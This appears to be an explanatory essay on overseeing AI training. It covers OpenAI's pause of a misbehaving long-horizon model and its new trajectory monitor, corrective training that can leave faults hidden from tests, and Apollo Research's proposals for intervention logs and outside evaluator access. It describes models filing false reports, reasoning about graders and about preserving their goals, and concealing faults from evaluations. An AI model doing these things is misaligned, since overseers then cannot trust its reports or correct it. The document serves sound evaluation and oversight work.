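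OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case from the same year. During limited internal use, a model that OpenAI had trained to work on tasks for long periods failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests, improved the model's alignment on long tasks, and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions instead of single ones. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

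Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed actions to be of low severity. Replaying known failures is a good minimum check, and developers should add those failures to the test battery permanently. The results are weaker evidence about new failures, because OpenAI designed the safeguards using what it had learned from these incidents.

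### Correcting the model until the test passes

OpenAI's response to that case included both better tests and more training. Doing both is reasonable once, but if a developer trains the model after every alarm until the score looks normal, the score becomes a training target and is no longer independent evidence.

Suppose, for example, that half of all faults are easy to remove and half are hard. Each round of corrective training removes an easy fault 50% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. For either type, another 10% of the time, the model keeps the fault but stops showing it in the test. Otherwise the score stays high and the developer tries again.

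If the score returns to normal after the first round, there is a 25% chance that the fault is only hidden. If it takes five rounds, the chance is 45%, because a fault that has survived four rounds is probably hard to fix. The final score is the same in both cases, so knowing the number of rounds makes it much easier to judge how far to trust that score.

Apollo Research worries most about signals that developers say they don't train on, such as the model's written reasoning. Each time this reasoning sets off an alarm, adding training examples of nicer reasoning may be sensible, but after enough repetitions, the effect is hard to distinguish from penalising the alarming reasoning directly. This may be why o3's reasoning about graders became so rare before release.

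Apollo Research therefore proposes that developers log every intervention, with what they saw and what they did about it. For the invented run, part of the log might read:

| Step | Observation | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | False reports at 19%, confirmed by retest | Continued, because the later honesty training should fix it | 20% at step 4,000 |
| 4,000 | Still at 20% | Added 2,000 examples of honest reports | 8% at step 5,000 |
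| 5,000 | Still above the 5% target | Added 2,000 more examples, written in the style of the test | 5% at step 6,000 |

Neither the score curve nor the log shows conclusively why the rate fell after step 4,000. But the last log entry is a clear reason for suspicion, because the new examples resembled the test. A reviewer would want to see results on different tasks before believing the 5% figure.

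Developers will probably reply that fixing faults is the whole purpose of testing. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company runs evaluations throughout training to inform its training, launch and mitigation plans. According to Apollo Research, developers' staff also tend to believe that most faults have local causes, such as bad fine-tuning examples or a broken reward model. Repairing a broken reward model removes the reason for the behaviour and puts little pressure on the model to hide it.

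This defence works well for repairs that remove a cause but poorly for those that only add examples of the desired behaviour. Apollo Research suspects that teams have an incentive to conclude that a fault was local, since that lets them fix it quickly and move on. A log would let others check how often the supposed cause was the real one. They could not use it to judge how much correction is too much, because nobody has yet established a measure for that.

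### Outside access to intermediate checkpoints

If a developer keeps such a log private, outsiders have little reason to trust the conclusions. Apollo Research proposes several levels of access for outside evaluators.

| Access | What it adds | Risk to the developer's secrets |
|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the evaluator's tests and returns the answers | Can reveal a propensity that rises and disappears during training | The model's written reasoning, in bulk |
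| The evaluator tests checkpoints directly | Lets the evaluator follow up on odd results | The same |
| The evaluator inspects training data, environments and attempts | Can show whether training rewarded the behaviour | Data in bulk, plus details of the training method |
| The evaluator reviews the log of decisions | Shows how much correction went into the model | Lower, because the developer can redact the log |

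Tests run by the developer are the easiest to start with, and Apollo Research thinks developers should try them right away. But the evaluator has to trust that the developer ran the tests properly and on the right checkpoints. Recording each checkpoint's checksum when it is saved would make later substitutions easier to detect. Giving the evaluator direct access is more useful, because an evaluator who sees something odd can write new prompts immediately.

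Neither level shows what happened in training. A model might reason about preserving its goals in an evaluator's test but never in its training tasks. If it did so in training and was rewarded, that would be much more worrying, and only the training records could show it. The records could also show whether the behaviour came from one bad dataset, which is fairly easy to fix, or from a weak pressure across hundreds of environments.

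Secrets are harder to protect from an outside evaluator when a small amount of information is enough to do damage. Training data and written reasoning are valuable to a competitor mainly in bulk, so a developer can keep them on its own machines and limit how much the evaluator can copy out. An algorithmic trick may fit into a sentence that an evaluator can remember, so the developer has to rely on confidentiality agreements. Evaluators need some of this knowledge to analyse reinforcement-learning attempts properly, including the training objective and how the developer filters bad attempts. Running an evaluator's code is also a security risk, but the developer could reduce it by having AI agents scan the code first.

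Apollo Research suggests three ways to limit what a pilot exposes:

- The developer shares only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. In the invented run, that would be the data from steps 2,500 to 3,000.
- The two sides work on an old run, whose secrets have lost much of their value.
- The evaluator sends instructions for an LLM judge, and the developer runs the judge on its private data and returns the scores, perhaps with a few of the highest-scoring examples.

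The reward-seeking study of o3 is close to such a pilot, because Apollo Research's staff had access to checkpoints of a model that is now old. But the study was a joint project with OpenAI, not an independent assessment of a model awaiting release.

Access has begun to widen. 卜 links to a report from September 23 that OpenAI would allow third parties to assess the safety of models during training and development. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to include embedded evaluators with access similar to employees'. An embedded evaluator could in principle see all four levels, including decisions that are never logged.

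*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about evaluators' competence and their independence from the companies they assess, and wider access alone would not resolve either. Apollo Research intends to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in making them standard. It acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a scheming model in the wild, so even an evaluator with perfect access would not know for certain how to test for one. Evaluators need access to develop those methods, but developers hesitate to grant it until the methods exist. Sharing old runs and narrow slices of data is the easiest way out of that impasse, and it would let both sides practise before an alarm sounds on an important run.
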